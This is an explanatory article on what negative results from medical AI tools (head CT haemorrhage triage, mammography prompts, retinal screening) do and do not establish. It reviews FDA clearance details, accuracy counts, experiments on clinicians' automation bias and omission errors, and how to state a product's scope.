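# Reporting what was and was not checked when a medical AI finds nothing

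## What a negative output says and what it leaves out

Medical AI systems that analyse scans, tissue slides, eye photographs or patient records each search for a limited list of conditions. When a system does not detect its target, the user gets a negative output, which may be a sentence, a low score, a blank panel or no alert at all. Most patients assessed by these systems do not have the target condition, so negative outputs are usually more common than positive ones. They are also harder to interpret, because a positive output identifies a suspected finding that a clinician can examine, while a negative output provides no finding to examine and often no indication of what the system checked.

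Suppose a 70-year-old falls at home and arrives in an emergency department with a headache. The hospital takes a computed tomography (CT) scan of the head without contrast dye, AI software analyses the images, and the radiologist's reading list shows "no intracranial haemorrhage suspected", meaning no suspected bleeding inside the skull. The radiologist still does not know:

- which kinds of bleeding the software looks for, and how small a bleed it can detect;
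- whether it looks for anything else, such as a fracture, a tumour or a stroke caused by a clot;
- whether this patient and this scan resemble the ones on which the manufacturer tested it;
- how close the scan came to triggering an alert;
- whether the analysis finished, and whether it used the right set of images;
- how often a scan with this result turns out to contain a bleed after all.

Products sold for much the same job check for different things. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears medical software for sale and publishes a summary of each product. FDA (2023) cleared Annalise Enterprise CTB Triage Trauma for patients aged 22 or older and for four groups of bleeding: acute subdural or epidural (between the skull and the brain), acute subarachnoid (over the brain's surface), within the brain tissue, and within the brain's fluid-filled chambers. Rapid SDH, according to FDA,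 covers only subdural bleeding over the cerebral hemispheres. Products can also have size limits. When FDA (2026) cleared a related Annalise product in March, the manufacturer compared it with a competitor, Rapid ICH, which is stated to reliably identify bleeds of 0.4 ml (about eight drops) or more.

### Four kinds of system

Detection aids, such as Paige Prostate for digitised slides of prostate biopsies, mark places on an image for a clinician to examine. According to the product's entry in the US device database, AccessGUDID's *Paige Prostate*, the pathologist reviews the slide first, and if the software detects suspicious tissue, it then supplies the coordinates of the single spot most likely to be cancer. FDA presented the software as a supplement to the pathologist's own review, useful when the first reading has not identified the area of concern. The negative output is a slide with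 no coordinates, although MedTech Dive reported that the software also sorts slides into suspicious and not suspicious, which would make the negative explicit. Even on a marked slide, the software leaves the rest of the tissue unmarked, whether or not it contains cancer.

Triage software (CADt, for computer-aided triage) moves suspected urgent cases up a reading list and leaves every case for a clinician to read. The Annalise haemorrhage product sends a notification only when it detects a suspected bleed, and it never lowers a scan's priority. FDA cleared it on the condition that clinicians do not use its results to rule out a finding. A negative output is therefore usually the absence of a notification, and the scan keeps its place in the queue. What the radiologist sees may also depend on other software. Scaida BrainCT-ICH, which FDA (2025) cleared, has no user interface. It returns its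 result to a separate worklist program, and the hospital chooses whether to display it. For the same negative result, one hospital could show "no haemorrhage suspected" and another could show an empty cell.

Risk scores condense many measurements into one number. A model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, might take vital signs and laboratory results from the patient's record and recalculate the risk as new values come in. Staff receive an alert when the number crosses a threshold. Below the threshold, they may see a low number, a green marker or, in many designs, nothing.

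Autonomous screening tools give a result without a specialist reading the image. One established use is detecting diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. iPredict-DR, which FDA (2026) cleared in July, runs in primary care and endocrinology clinics, where a health worker with at most half an hour of self-training photographs both eyes. The result is "more than mild DR detected", "more than mild DR not detected", or a statement that the image quality was insufficient. The negative result is explicit but easy to over-read. "Not detected" covers patients with mild retinopathy as well as those with none. The software assesses only retinopathy, so a patient with glaucoma could receive the same result. An earlier product, IDx-DR, included an instruction and a time limit in its negative result, which the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018) gave as "negative for more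 than mild diabetic retinopathy; rescreen in 12 months".

### Five situations that can look the same

Suppose now that the hospital's reading list displays only positive notifications. The fallen patient's scan has none. Five quite different things could have happened.

The software may have received the right images, finished its analysis and found nothing. Most such results are correct. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a meta-analysis of 51 studies, found that these algorithms detect 94.5% of haemorrhages. *Real-world multimetric comparison of four commercial artificial intelligence solutions for intracranial hemorrhage* (2026) found a range of 85% to 92% on 436 emergency scans from one Korean hospital, or four to eight missed bleeds out of 52. The four tools missed 17% to 35% of the small bleeds and none of the large ones.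 (The paper gives the dividing line as 10 cubic millimetres, almost certainly a slip for millilitres, since the average bleed would otherwise be about the size of a grain of rice.) The study excluded 21 scans with significant motion artefacts and 71 with significant metal artefacts before testing, so its results describe fairly clean images, which an elderly patient who could not lie still might not have produced.

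A scan can also contain something that the software scores too low to report. The software gives each scan a score and sends a notification only if the score passes a chosen cut-off, called the operating point. FDA published results for the Annalise product at three operating points for subdural and epidural bleeding on thin-slice scans. At the lowest, 0.060, the software flagged 91.4% of scans with such a bleed and left 86.7% of the others unflagged. At the highest, 0.136, those shares were 86.5% and 96.9%. A scan scoring 0.10 would therefore trigger a notification at a hospital using the lowest cut-off but not at one using the highest. Detection was also lower on thicker slices, at 82.4% with the 0.060 cut-off. A visible score would let the radiologist see that a scan fell just below the cut-off, but one of the four tools in the Korean comparison gave only a yes or a no. *Diagnostic performance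 and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm for the detection* (Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues, 2026) investigated the AI's confidence score as a threshold for clinical use, using 2,960 head CTs.

The patient's problem may also lie outside the system's scope (the findings, body regions, patients and input types for which the manufacturer built and tested it). A haemorrhage tool sends no notification for a stroke caused by a clot. Adding a tool for infarcts, the areas of dead tissue that such strokes leave, would cover only some of these cases. The infarct product that FDA cleared in March 2026 excludes infarcts that are venous, in the brainstem or lacunar (small and deep in the brain), and it requires a core of dead tissue of at least 5 ml. Its labelling includes a warning that an infarct may be present even without a notification. The same clearance summary contains the manufacturer's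 estimate that a competing tool, which looks for blockages in two large arteries, leaves about 70% of patients with clot-caused strokes untriaged. The manufacturer has an interest in pointing out a rival's gaps, but the estimate is based on which arteries the rival covers, so even a perfectly accurate version of that tool would have the same gap.

A fourth possibility is that the analysis started and failed, perhaps because the patient moved or a file was incomplete. Retinal screening tools have a separate output for this. In the trials of AEYE-DS, which FDA (2024) cleared, an operator could submit photographs up to six times, and if any image was still too poor, the result was "insufficient quality". Triage software that sends notifications only for suspected findings does not show such a failure on the reading list unless the hospital adds a status for it. A partial failure is even harder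 to notice. The 2026 Annalise product uses a separate model to choose which image series within a scan to analyse, and a wrong choice could lead to a completed analysis of unsuitable images.

Finally, nobody may have asked the software to analyse the scan. Scaida BrainCT-ICH waits for a request from the worklist program, so a mislabelled scan or a broken connection could mean no request and no result. Every scan also has no result for a short time after the patient leaves the scanner. The manufacturer of the Annalise products measured an average turnaround of 81.6 seconds, and the figure for Rapid NCCT Stroke, another triage tool, is 2.5 minutes. An emergency doctor who opens the images immediately could mistake a pending analysis for a negative one.

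An explicit sentence can remove some of this ambiguity, depending on which program writes it. If the AI software writes "no intracranial haemorrhage suspected" only after completing an analysis, the radiologist can rule out that the analysis failed or never ran. All five explanations remain possible if the worklist program displays the sentence whenever it has no positive result.

### Counting right and wrong outputs

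The trial behind iPredict-DR's clearance provides real counts for the basic measures of accuracy. The manufacturer compared the software's results for 871 people with diabetes with expert graders' judgments, which were based on more detailed images of the same eyes.

| | Software: detected | Software: not detected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy present | 184 | 31 | 215 |
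| More than mild retinopathy absent | 54 | 602 | 656 |
| Total | 238 | 633 | 871 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags, here 184 of 215 (85.6%). The 31 it missed are false negatives. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag, here 602 of 656 (91.8%). The 54 it flagged wrongly are false positives. Both percentages are calculated along the table's rows, which group people by whether they have the condition. A clinician with a negative result does not know which row the patient belongs in and needs the "not detected" column, where 31 of 633 results, about one in twenty, were wrong. That share depends on how common the condition is among the people tested.

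Two features of the trial make the counts slightly uncertain. According to FDA's summary, the analysis treated a person as having the disease if the graders could not grade the reference images, so some of the 31 may be people whose true condition nobody established. The software also rated the photographs of eight people as inadequate. The table accounts for all 871, so those eight must be counted in one of its two output columns, even though "insufficient quality" is neither a positive nor a negative result.

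### Errors of omission and commission

A wrong output harms a patient through what somebody then does or fails to do. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output, or the lack of one, instead of one's own search and judgment, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the clinician acts on a wrong flag. For example, a doctor might stop a blood thinner that the patient needs because of a false haemorrhage alert. Negative outputs lead to errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because the system flagged nothing, and sends home a patient with a small bleed that a careful look at the scan would have revealed. A clinician who reads every case may still find a bleed that the software missed, but when an autonomous screening tool wrongly clears a patient, there is no second reader to catch the mistake.

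Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose the term "AI Omission Trust" for treating a missing alert or a low-risk score as positive evidence that the patient is safe, regardless of the system's false-negative rate. They reserve "automation bias" for reliance on a recommendation that the clinician can see and evaluate. In one of their examples, staff recheck vital signs less often because of a low sepsis score. They argue that the usual remedy for over-reliance, making clinicians commit to their own judgment before they see the AI's recommendation, cannot work when there is no recommendation. They also argue that the resulting harm leaves no trace of the AI in incident records.

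The distinction is useful, but both arguments depend on how a hospital sets up its system. A hospital could require radiologists to record their own reading of every scan before any AI result appears, which would cover negative scans too. Software can also log a completed negative analysis, which would give a later investigator a record to examine. Researchers who study decision support have long counted omission errors as a product of automation bias, so the new term mostly describes a narrower case of a known problem. Karraz and Shahin describe the idea as conceptual and say that it still needs empirical testing.

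How much effort should go into reporting a negative output depends first on whether clinicians search less after seeing one. If they do, the developer and the hospital have to state which findings, patients and inputs the system covered, record whether the analysis ran, and withhold the negative if it did not. It makes sense to calculate the chance that a negative is wrong, and to choose the wording and display, only after those steps. Sepsis alerts, pathology slides, screening without a clinician and AI-written reports each complicate the process differently. An audit after deployment has to check the results against what happened to the patients.

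## Whether clinicians search less after a negative output

Most of the evidence comes from breast screening, where clinicians known as readers examine mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall each woman for further tests. Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms has been sold since the late 1990s, so researchers have had a long time to study what happens when the marks are missing.

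A convincing experiment must take cancers that the software missed and compare how often readers recall them with and without seeing its output. The comparison is needed because software and people tend to find the same cases hard, so readers may miss many of these cancers even without the output. In one British trial, the software correctly marked 37 of the 45 cancers that most readers found unaided, but only 4 of the 15 that at least half of them missed.

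### Mammography prompts in the early 2000s

The British trial tested ImageChecker, a computer-aided detection (CAD) tool that places marks, called prompts, on a mammogram. Fifty readers examined 180 cases, including 60 cancers, once with prompts and once without, in random order. The prompts had no significant effect on the readers' sensitivity or specificity. However, the software missed only about 16 of the cancers, too few to show how readers respond to a missing prompt.

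In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled a harder set of 60 cases. Thirty were cancers, and the software had missed 20 of them, placing no mark on nine and marking only the wrong places on eleven. Twenty readers from the earlier trial examined the set with prompts and recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% in the trial. The team then recruited 19 other readers to examine the same set without prompts, to find out whether the cases or the software were responsible for the lower rate.

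| Correct decisions | With prompts (20 readers) | Without prompts (19 readers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers with no mark (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Cancers marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Healthy cases with no mark (18) | 94% | 88% |
| Healthy cases with marks (12) | 92% | 87% |

The cases were hard, since even readers without prompts found fewer than half of the unmarked cancers. Six senior readers, who were told where each cancer was, helped identify six that were probably invisible on a mammogram. Excluding those six, readers found 33% of the unmarked cancers with prompts and 54% without, still a significant difference.

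The readers with prompts made fewer recalls in every row of the table, including for cancers that the software had marked correctly. They may have been more reluctant to recall anyone, with or without prompts, because the team could not assign readers to the two groups at random. A crude correction is to subtract the 9-point gap on correctly marked cancers (which was not statistically significant) from the 25-point gap on unmarked ones, which would leave about 16 points attributable to the missing marks.

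Alberdi and colleagues proposed two ways a missing prompt could mislead readers. Readers might relax, stop searching too early and never see the cancer. Or they might see an ambiguous spot, notice the software hasn't marked it, and decide it is harmless. In the second case, the reader has searched properly but has used a detection aid as a diagnostic opinion. Participants were told to look at the films before the prompts, which should protect against the first mechanism more than the second.

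Readers also seemed not to notice how badly the software was doing. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the original trial. Five thought its prompts had been more useful than before, because fewer were distracting.

The team later reanalysed the original trial in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) to see whether its average result concealed opposite effects. They rated each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it unaided. They rated each reader's skill as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which gives 0 for a reader who cannot tell cancers from healthy cases and 1 for a perfect reader. They used logistic regression to estimate the probability that a reader of a given skill would recall a cancer of a given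 difficulty, with and without prompts. The difference between the two probabilities is the software's estimated effect.

Prompts raised the sensitivity of the 44 less skilled readers by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers. They lowered the sensitivity of the six most skilled readers by 14.5 points on the 15 difficult cancers (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). The second result rests on about 90 decisions, and Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cutoffs for skill and difficulty after seeing the data. The six were also selected for their performance in one round of reading, and some of them will have been lucky, so they would probably have done worse in a second round even without prompts. Povyakalo and colleagues doubted that this explained their result, but it could account for a good part of it. Unaided, the six found 40% of the difficult cancers and the other readers found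 29%. With prompts, the six found about 26%, so losing their whole advantage over the other readers would account for most of the drop.

The reanalysis also found no significant effect on the top readers when restricted to cancers the software had missed. It is therefore better evidence that an average can hide gains and losses than that missing prompts caused the losses.

### A false "normal" on chest X-rays

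A later experiment showed radiologists explicit negative results. Between September 2020 and January 2022, six radiologists examined the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the radiologists believed they were testing new AI programs, but the experimenters had written the results themselves. Each X-ray was labelled "Normal" or "Abnormal", and an experimenter also read the label aloud. Twelve of these results were deliberately wrong, with four cancers labelled normal and eight healthy patients labelled abnormal.

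Depending on the session, the experimenters told the radiologists that the hospital would either keep the AI result in the patient's file or delete it. In the last session, they also added a box around any region that the AI classified as abnormal. One radiologist saw through the cover story, so the analysis included only the other five.

| Session | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" | Needless follow-up when the AI said "abnormal" |
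|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The radiologists had found nearly all of these four cancers unaided, so the false "normal" explains the misses much better than case difficulty does. The exact percentages are less reliable, because five radiologists and four cancers give only 20 readings per session.

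The differences between the three AI sessions are even less certain. Radiologists missed cancers less often when the AI result would be deleted, but this difference was not statistically significant. They missed significantly fewer in the session with boxes, although a cancer labelled normal had no box in any session. The researchers suggested that boxes on other images saved effort, leaving radiologists more attention for the images without one. Practice may also explain the difference, since the session with boxes always came last. When the AI was right, the radiologists were more accurate in all three sessions than they had been without it.

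Wrong advice about severity can have an even larger effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion. They made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, a wrong suggestion cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These percentages do not separate falsely reassuring suggestions from falsely alarming ones. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. Adding explanations also had limited benefit in an experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*.

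### Tracking where readers look

None of these experiments measured searching itself. A team led from the University of Nottingham measured it with eye-tracking cameras and published the results in *Radiology* in July 2026. The team's conference abstract, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), describes ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, who each read 60 mammograms twice. They first read the cases unaided. Six weeks later, they read them again with AI software from Lunit, which marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion.

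The team deliberately chose many cases that the AI had got wrong. It had missed 14 cancers and wrongly marked 14 healthy women. It had correctly marked another 26 cancers and left the remaining six healthy women unmarked. Pathology results or three years of follow-up established who had cancer.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% in the first round, without AI, to 39% in the second, with AI. The typical reader went from recalling ten of the 14 to recalling five or six. Because the same people read the same mammograms both times, neither difficult cancers nor a weaker group of readers can explain the drop. This is the main advantage over the 2004 experiment, which had to compare two different groups.

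Every reader did the unaided round first, so an alternative explanation is that readers may have become less willing to recall anyone by the second round, whatever the AI showed them. The results for the 14 healthy women whom the AI wrongly marked fit that explanation. Median specificity for these women rose from 21% to 39%, so the typical reader correctly cleared three of them unaided and five or six with AI, whereas simply following the marks would have led readers to recall more of them. A general shift towards fewer recalls would produce both changes. Such a shift should also have lowered sensitivity on the 26 correctly marked cancers, so that result can help separate the explanations.

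The AI may also have caused the improvement on healthy women. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces one of these cases. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on the images without AI, and two did so with it. The software placed three marks on the images, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. A reader already worried about a spot could find a score of 10% reassuring, so a weak positive output could work much like a negative one.

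The eye-tracking results are more modest than the change in detection. A fixation is a pause of the gaze on one spot. On cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). In a mammogram with no visible marks, which took a median of 25 seconds to read, that amounts to less than one fixation. Fixations also became slightly shorter, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, on the healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked. (AuntMinnie attributes this second result to the missed cancers, but the team's abstract attributes it to the wrongly marked cases.)

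Taib and colleagues interpret the lower fixation rate as reduced search effort that left lesions undetected. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes them as adding that eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong. This is hard to reconcile with reduced effort alone, because a reader with an unmarked mammogram cannot know whether the AI missed a cancer or correctly found nothing, so reduced effort should affect both kinds of case. The experiment included only six correctly unmarked cases, which may have been too few to detect a change.

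Alternatively, the missing fixations may have been second looks. A reader working alone might notice an odd patch of tissue and return to it several times, but glance at it only once if the software left it unmarked. The lower fixation rate would then result from dismissing the cancer, the second mechanism Alberdi and colleagues proposed, and telling readers to search longer would not solve the problem. Researchers could test this by checking whether readers who missed a cancer had ever looked at it.

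*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), an earlier eye-tracking study, reached the more favourable conclusion that AI made radiologists' search more efficient. With AI, radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately, and they spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient if the AI has marked the right area, but a cancer that the AI missed is likely to lie in the part of the breast that now gets less attention.

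The 32-point drop is probably a poor guide to the size of the effect in ordinary screening. Two thirds of the women in the Nottingham set had cancer, and the AI had missed 35% of those cancers. Hall reports that the team acknowledged three limits: few correctly unmarked cases, software from a single vendor, and readers with little experience with AI. Their inexperience could have inflated or reduced the effect, since new users may be unusually trusting or unusually sceptical.

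### Why everyday use may look different

In a prospective study of nearly 10,000 head CT scans, Savage and colleagues (2024) found no significant change in sensitivity for bleeding when radiologists worked with AI. This does not necessarily contradict the experiments, because they report what happens to the cases the AI missed, while a study of everyday use usually reports sensitivity across all cases, most of which the AI detected.

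The relationship between the two is simple. If the AI misses a share *m* of bleeds, radiologists' detection of those bleeds falls by *d*, and their detection of the bleeds it flags rises by *g*, then

overall change in sensitivity = (1 − *m*) × *g* − *m* × *d*.

Suppose that the AI misses 10% of bleeds, and that radiologists would find 90% of these unaided but only 80% after a negative output. Suppose also that they find 99% of the bleeds the AI flags, with or without its output. Overall sensitivity would then fall from 98.1% to 97.1%, which means ten more missed bleeds per thousand. Even a study with 1,000 bleeds in each group would detect a difference of that size only about three times in ten.

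The null result makes an effect as large as the one in the Nottingham experiment look unlikely for this task, though a smaller one remains plausible. With the same 10% miss rate, a 32-point fall in sensitivity on the bleeds the AI missed would lower overall sensitivity by more than three points. Better detection of flagged bleeds could offset a loss of that size only if radiologists had been missing a fair number of them before.

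Studies of routine practice can also overlook the errors that would result if radiologists searched less after a negative output, namely bleeds that both the AI and the radiologist miss. Neither the scan's report nor the AI's output reveals such an error, so researchers who re-examine only the scans on which the AI and the radiologist disagreed will not find it and will overestimate sensitivity. An experiment avoids this because the researchers know the right answers beforehand.

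Experiments have the opposite weakness, which is that people behave differently in a test. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compared radiologists' decisions on a set with many cancers against the original screening decisions. Without AI, the radiologists in the test were more ready to suspect cancer than the original readers, with markedly higher sensitivity and markedly lower specificity. AI support then lowered their sensitivity by 7%, raised their specificity by 28% and cut the average time for two readers to assess a case from 21 seconds to 13. Some of the cancers that readers catch without AI but miss with it in an experiment may therefore be ones they would have missed in ordinary screening anyway.

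The form of the negative output may also matter. In the chest X-ray experiment, the radiologists saw and heard an explicit "normal" for every image that the AI did not classify as abnormal. Mammography readers in the experiments knew that the software had analysed every case. If a head CT tool sends notifications only for suspected bleeds, the radiologist receives nothing for other scans and may have no reason to think about the AI while reading them. The head CT result may therefore not apply to a product that displays "no haemorrhage suspected" beside each scan.

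Longer use could make the problem worse. An experiment lasts a few sessions, while a hospital may use the same product for years and see few of its errors. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, wrote in an editorial on the Nottingham study that even experienced radiologists who are used to good performance might overlook a change after a software update. Some evidence from practice about AI's total effect is encouraging, though. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes a prospective study in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists to about the level of breast specialists. The equation shows that they could still miss some extra cancers among those the AI does not mark.

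### Whether trust in silence is a separate bias

Karraz and Shahin use the term "AI omission trust" for treating a missing alert or a low score as evidence of safety. They derive the concept from three older ideas. Signal detection theory implies that the more people trust a detector, the more they will infer from the absence of an alert. Research on cognitive closure suggests that people under time pressure welcome a reason to stop searching. People also judge harm from inaction less severely than harm from action, which Karraz and Shahin think helps explain why such errors go unnoticed.

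Other researchers had already used the term "automation bias" to cover this behaviour. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka counted omission errors as one form of automation bias and traced them to problems that the aid had not detected. In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues applied the same category to unmarked mammograms. The contrast Karraz and Shahin draw depends on their narrower definition of automation bias, which covers only visible recommendations. Their comparison table also describes AI omission trust as a special case of trust miscalibration, meaning confidence that does not match a system's reliability.

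Skitka's experiment was an early test of the same phenomenon. Eighty students performed a simulated flight task, watching gauges and a map and responding to 100 events. Half had an automated aid that announced events, and they knew that the aid was imperfect but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid did not announce six events, which were easy to see. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six (about 41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) among students without it.

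The students who used the aid guessed, on average, that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They underestimated the aid and still failed to check the gauges, which complicates the claim that omission errors come from too much trust. People may rely on an aid they consider unreliable because checking takes effort. If clinicians do the same, telling them a product's false-negative rate might change their opinion of the product more than their behaviour.

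The evidence on time pressure is mixed and indirect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, a task with no negative output. Wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgment in 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

The best argument for treating AI omission trust as a separate concept is that people might respond differently when an AI misses something than when it raises a false alert, as the Nottingham readers did. They missed more cancers when the AI failed to mark them but recalled fewer healthy women when it marked them wrongly. If AI omission trust and reliance on alerts vary independently, training staff to question alerts could leave omission trust unchanged. However, the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment followed both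 false "normal" and false "abnormal" results, and Skitka's students also obeyed wrong instructions from the aid in 3.92 of six cases on average. To settle this, researchers would have to measure both tendencies in the same clinicians and see whether those prone to one are prone to the other. Until such a study supports a separate concept, "omission error" describes the same behaviour with fewer assumptions.

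### When relying on a negative is reasonable

A clinician may be right to become less suspicious after a negative output. If a system detects most bleeds and rarely raises false alarms, a negative result makes a bleed less likely. Alberdi and colleagues made this point about ImageChecker, which placed an average of about two marks on each case. Since most marks were false alarms, a case with none was unusual and potentially more informative than a case with several. The students in Skitka's study also did better overall with the aid, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 without it, despite the events they missed.

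One way to test whether readers rely too much on AI is to compare the cancers they miss because of it with the extra cancers it helps them find. Suppose the AI misses 100 of 1,000 cancers. With the Nottingham figures as a pessimistic estimate, readers would find 71 of those 100 unaided and 39 with AI, a loss of 32. To offset this loss, the AI would have to help them find at least 32 more of the 900 cancers it marked, an improvement of 3.6 percentage points. Readers who already find nearly all of the marked cancers cannot improve that much, which may be why skilled readers could do worse with an aid that helps others.

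Breaking even on the total is a weak standard for a product whose safety case relies on a clinician reading every scan. The clinician's reading can catch what the software missed only to the extent that the software's result has not influenced it. A radiologist who spends a little less time on a scan after a negative output may be allocating effort well, but one who dismisses a suspicious spot because the software did not flag it has given up the protection that their own reading was meant to provide. Dismissing the spot might be justified if the software were known to be very accurate on spots of that type and size, but radiologists seldom have that information.

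Clinicians should never rely on a negative output for a condition that the system does not check for, however accurate the system is. A negative result from a haemorrhage tool gives no direct information about a tumour or a fracture. In the mammography and chest X-ray experiments, the wrong negatives all concerned the condition that the software was supposed to detect, so these experiments do not show how often a clinician who sees "no haemorrhage suspected" also searches less carefully for everything else.

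## Stating which findings, patients and inputs were covered

A clinician who sees "no haemorrhage suspected" needs a written record of what the software covers to work out what else to look for. A scope statement provides this record in five entries: the findings the software looks for, the body region, the patients, the type of scan or photograph, and whether the software used earlier examinations. A hospital can draft most of the statement in advance because only a few details change between patients.

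For products sold in the United States, most of the information is in FDA's public files. Manufacturers usually apply through the 510(k) route, in which they show that a product is as safe and effective as one already on the market. The file includes a page of "indications for use", which defines the product's purpose and patients, and a summary of the validation study that measured its accuracy. Customers receive instructions for use, which give more detail about inputs. The American College of Radiology (2026) described 510(k) summaries as the main public source on these products' limitations. It was responding to a manufacturer's petition to exempt some imaging software from 510(k) review, and warned that exempt products would have no summaries.

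For the patient who fell, whose hospital uses Annalise's haemorrhage triage product, the five entries might read as follows.

| Item | Where to find it | Vague entry | Specific entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings sought | Indications for use; the hospital's settings | Haemorrhage | Acute subdural, epidural or subarachnoid bleeding; bleeding in the brain tissue or ventricles |
| Body region | Indications for use, compared with the list of findings | Head | Inside the skull; not the skull bones, face or neck |
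| Patients | Indications for use; validation study | Adults | Aged 22 or older |
| Acquisition type | Instructions for use; validation study | CT | CT without contrast, slices up to 5 mm thick |
| Earlier examinations | Device description; the manufacturer | (no entry) | Current scan only |

### Findings and body region

The word "acute" matters for this patient because the indications that FDA cleared cover only acute subdural bleeding. Older people can develop a chronic subdural haematoma, a collection of old blood that builds up over weeks after a minor knock. The software might flag one, but a negative output does not rule it out. The indications for a2z-Unified-Triage, an abdominal CT tool, have a similar qualifier. They include an "unruptured" abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery, but not a ruptured one, which is much more urgent. Innolitics, a company that republishes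 FDA clearance documents, reproduces these indications in full.

Product names are a poor guide to which findings a product covers. Annalise Enterprise CXR Triage Trauma sounds as if it checks chest X-rays for injuries in general. According to Innolitics, its intended use covers only compression fractures of the spine, and its intended users work in bone health and fracture prevention programmes. An emergency doctor who relied on the name could expect it to detect a collapsed lung.

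The list can also change with the version, the country and the hospital. Version 3.110 of Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a chest X-ray tool, detected ten findings, none of them a fracture, according to *AI-Based CXR First Reading*. For version 4, Lunit (2025) lists 12 target findings, including fractures of the collarbone, shoulder blade, upper arm and ribs. Annalise's US triage product for head injuries covers four groups of bleeds, while the *Annalise Enterprise User Guide* (2024), written for Britain and several other countries, lists 130 findings on head CT. A hospital can ask Annalise to display only some of them. The scope statement therefore has to give the version and the findings the hospital has switched on.

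When stating the body region, the common mistake is to give the area scanned rather than the area the software checked. In January 2026, FDA cleared an Aidoc triage product for CT scans of the chest, abdomen or pelvis, but all 11 of its findings are in the abdomen or pelvis. Giving the region as "chest, abdomen and pelvis" would match the indications, but it could lead a clinician to think the software had checked for pneumonia.

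An entry that names only an organ can be too broad. FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter to healthcare providers about software that looks for blocked brain arteries, warned that manufacturers may not have designed or tested these products for every artery in the brain. The entry for such a tool should name the arteries it was designed and tested for.

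### Patients and type of scan

"Adult" has at least three meanings in these documents. The Royal College of Radiologists' AI register entry, *Annalise Enterprise CXR* (2024), describes the chest X-ray tool as being for adult patients and gives the minimum age as 16. For head CT, the minimum age is 18 in the user guide and 22 for the US triage product. A 19-year-old with a head injury would therefore be within scope in Britain but not in the United States.

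An age limit also shows little about whom the manufacturer tested. In the US validation study of Annalise's haemorrhage product, the test groups had average ages of 66 to 68 and were 77% to 82% white. The 70-year-old who fell resembles the typical test patient. A 25-year-old also meets the age limit, but FDA's summary has no separate accuracy figures for younger people.

Coverage can also depend on why the scan was ordered. The FDA cleared another Aidoc product for incidental pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung arteries that turns up on a scan ordered for something else. A patient scanned because of a suspected clot is outside the group for which Aidoc intended the product.

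cmTriage, which flags suspicious screening mammograms, shows how much an entry for acquisition type can hide. It analyses only two-dimensional mammograms, and FDA (2019) noted that US clinics increasingly also perform tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional technique, at the same visit. The radiologist then has two kinds of image and an AI result for one of them. The worklist shows either "Suspicious" or a blank, and neither indicates which images the software analysed. The manufacturer also limited its test to the four standard views, so the study provides no evidence about any additional ones.

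Contrast dye can be just as important on CT. The indications for Aidoc's 11-finding product cover scans with and without contrast. A footnote in FDA's summary qualifies this with the phrase "as applicable to indication-specific inclusion criteria", but the summary does not give those criteria. A hospital cannot tell from the public file which of the 11 findings Aidoc tested on scans without contrast, and would have to ask.

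Slice thickness affects some findings more than others. With the same cut-off, the drop in the Annalise product's sensitivity on thick slices was about three times as large for subdural and epidural bleeding as for bleeding in the brain tissue. The thick-slice and thin-slice tests used different numbers of cases, so the patients may account for part of the difference. Even so, "CT" is too vague an entry for a patient whose most likely bleed is subdural. (Whether a particular scan is good enough to analyse is a separate question, because the answer differs from one patient to the next.)

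### Earlier examinations

Radiologists usually compare a new scan with older ones, because a small nodule is much more worrying if it was half the size a year ago. Software that analyses only the current scan cannot detect changes since earlier scans, so a negative output means only that it found nothing in the current images suspicious enough to report.

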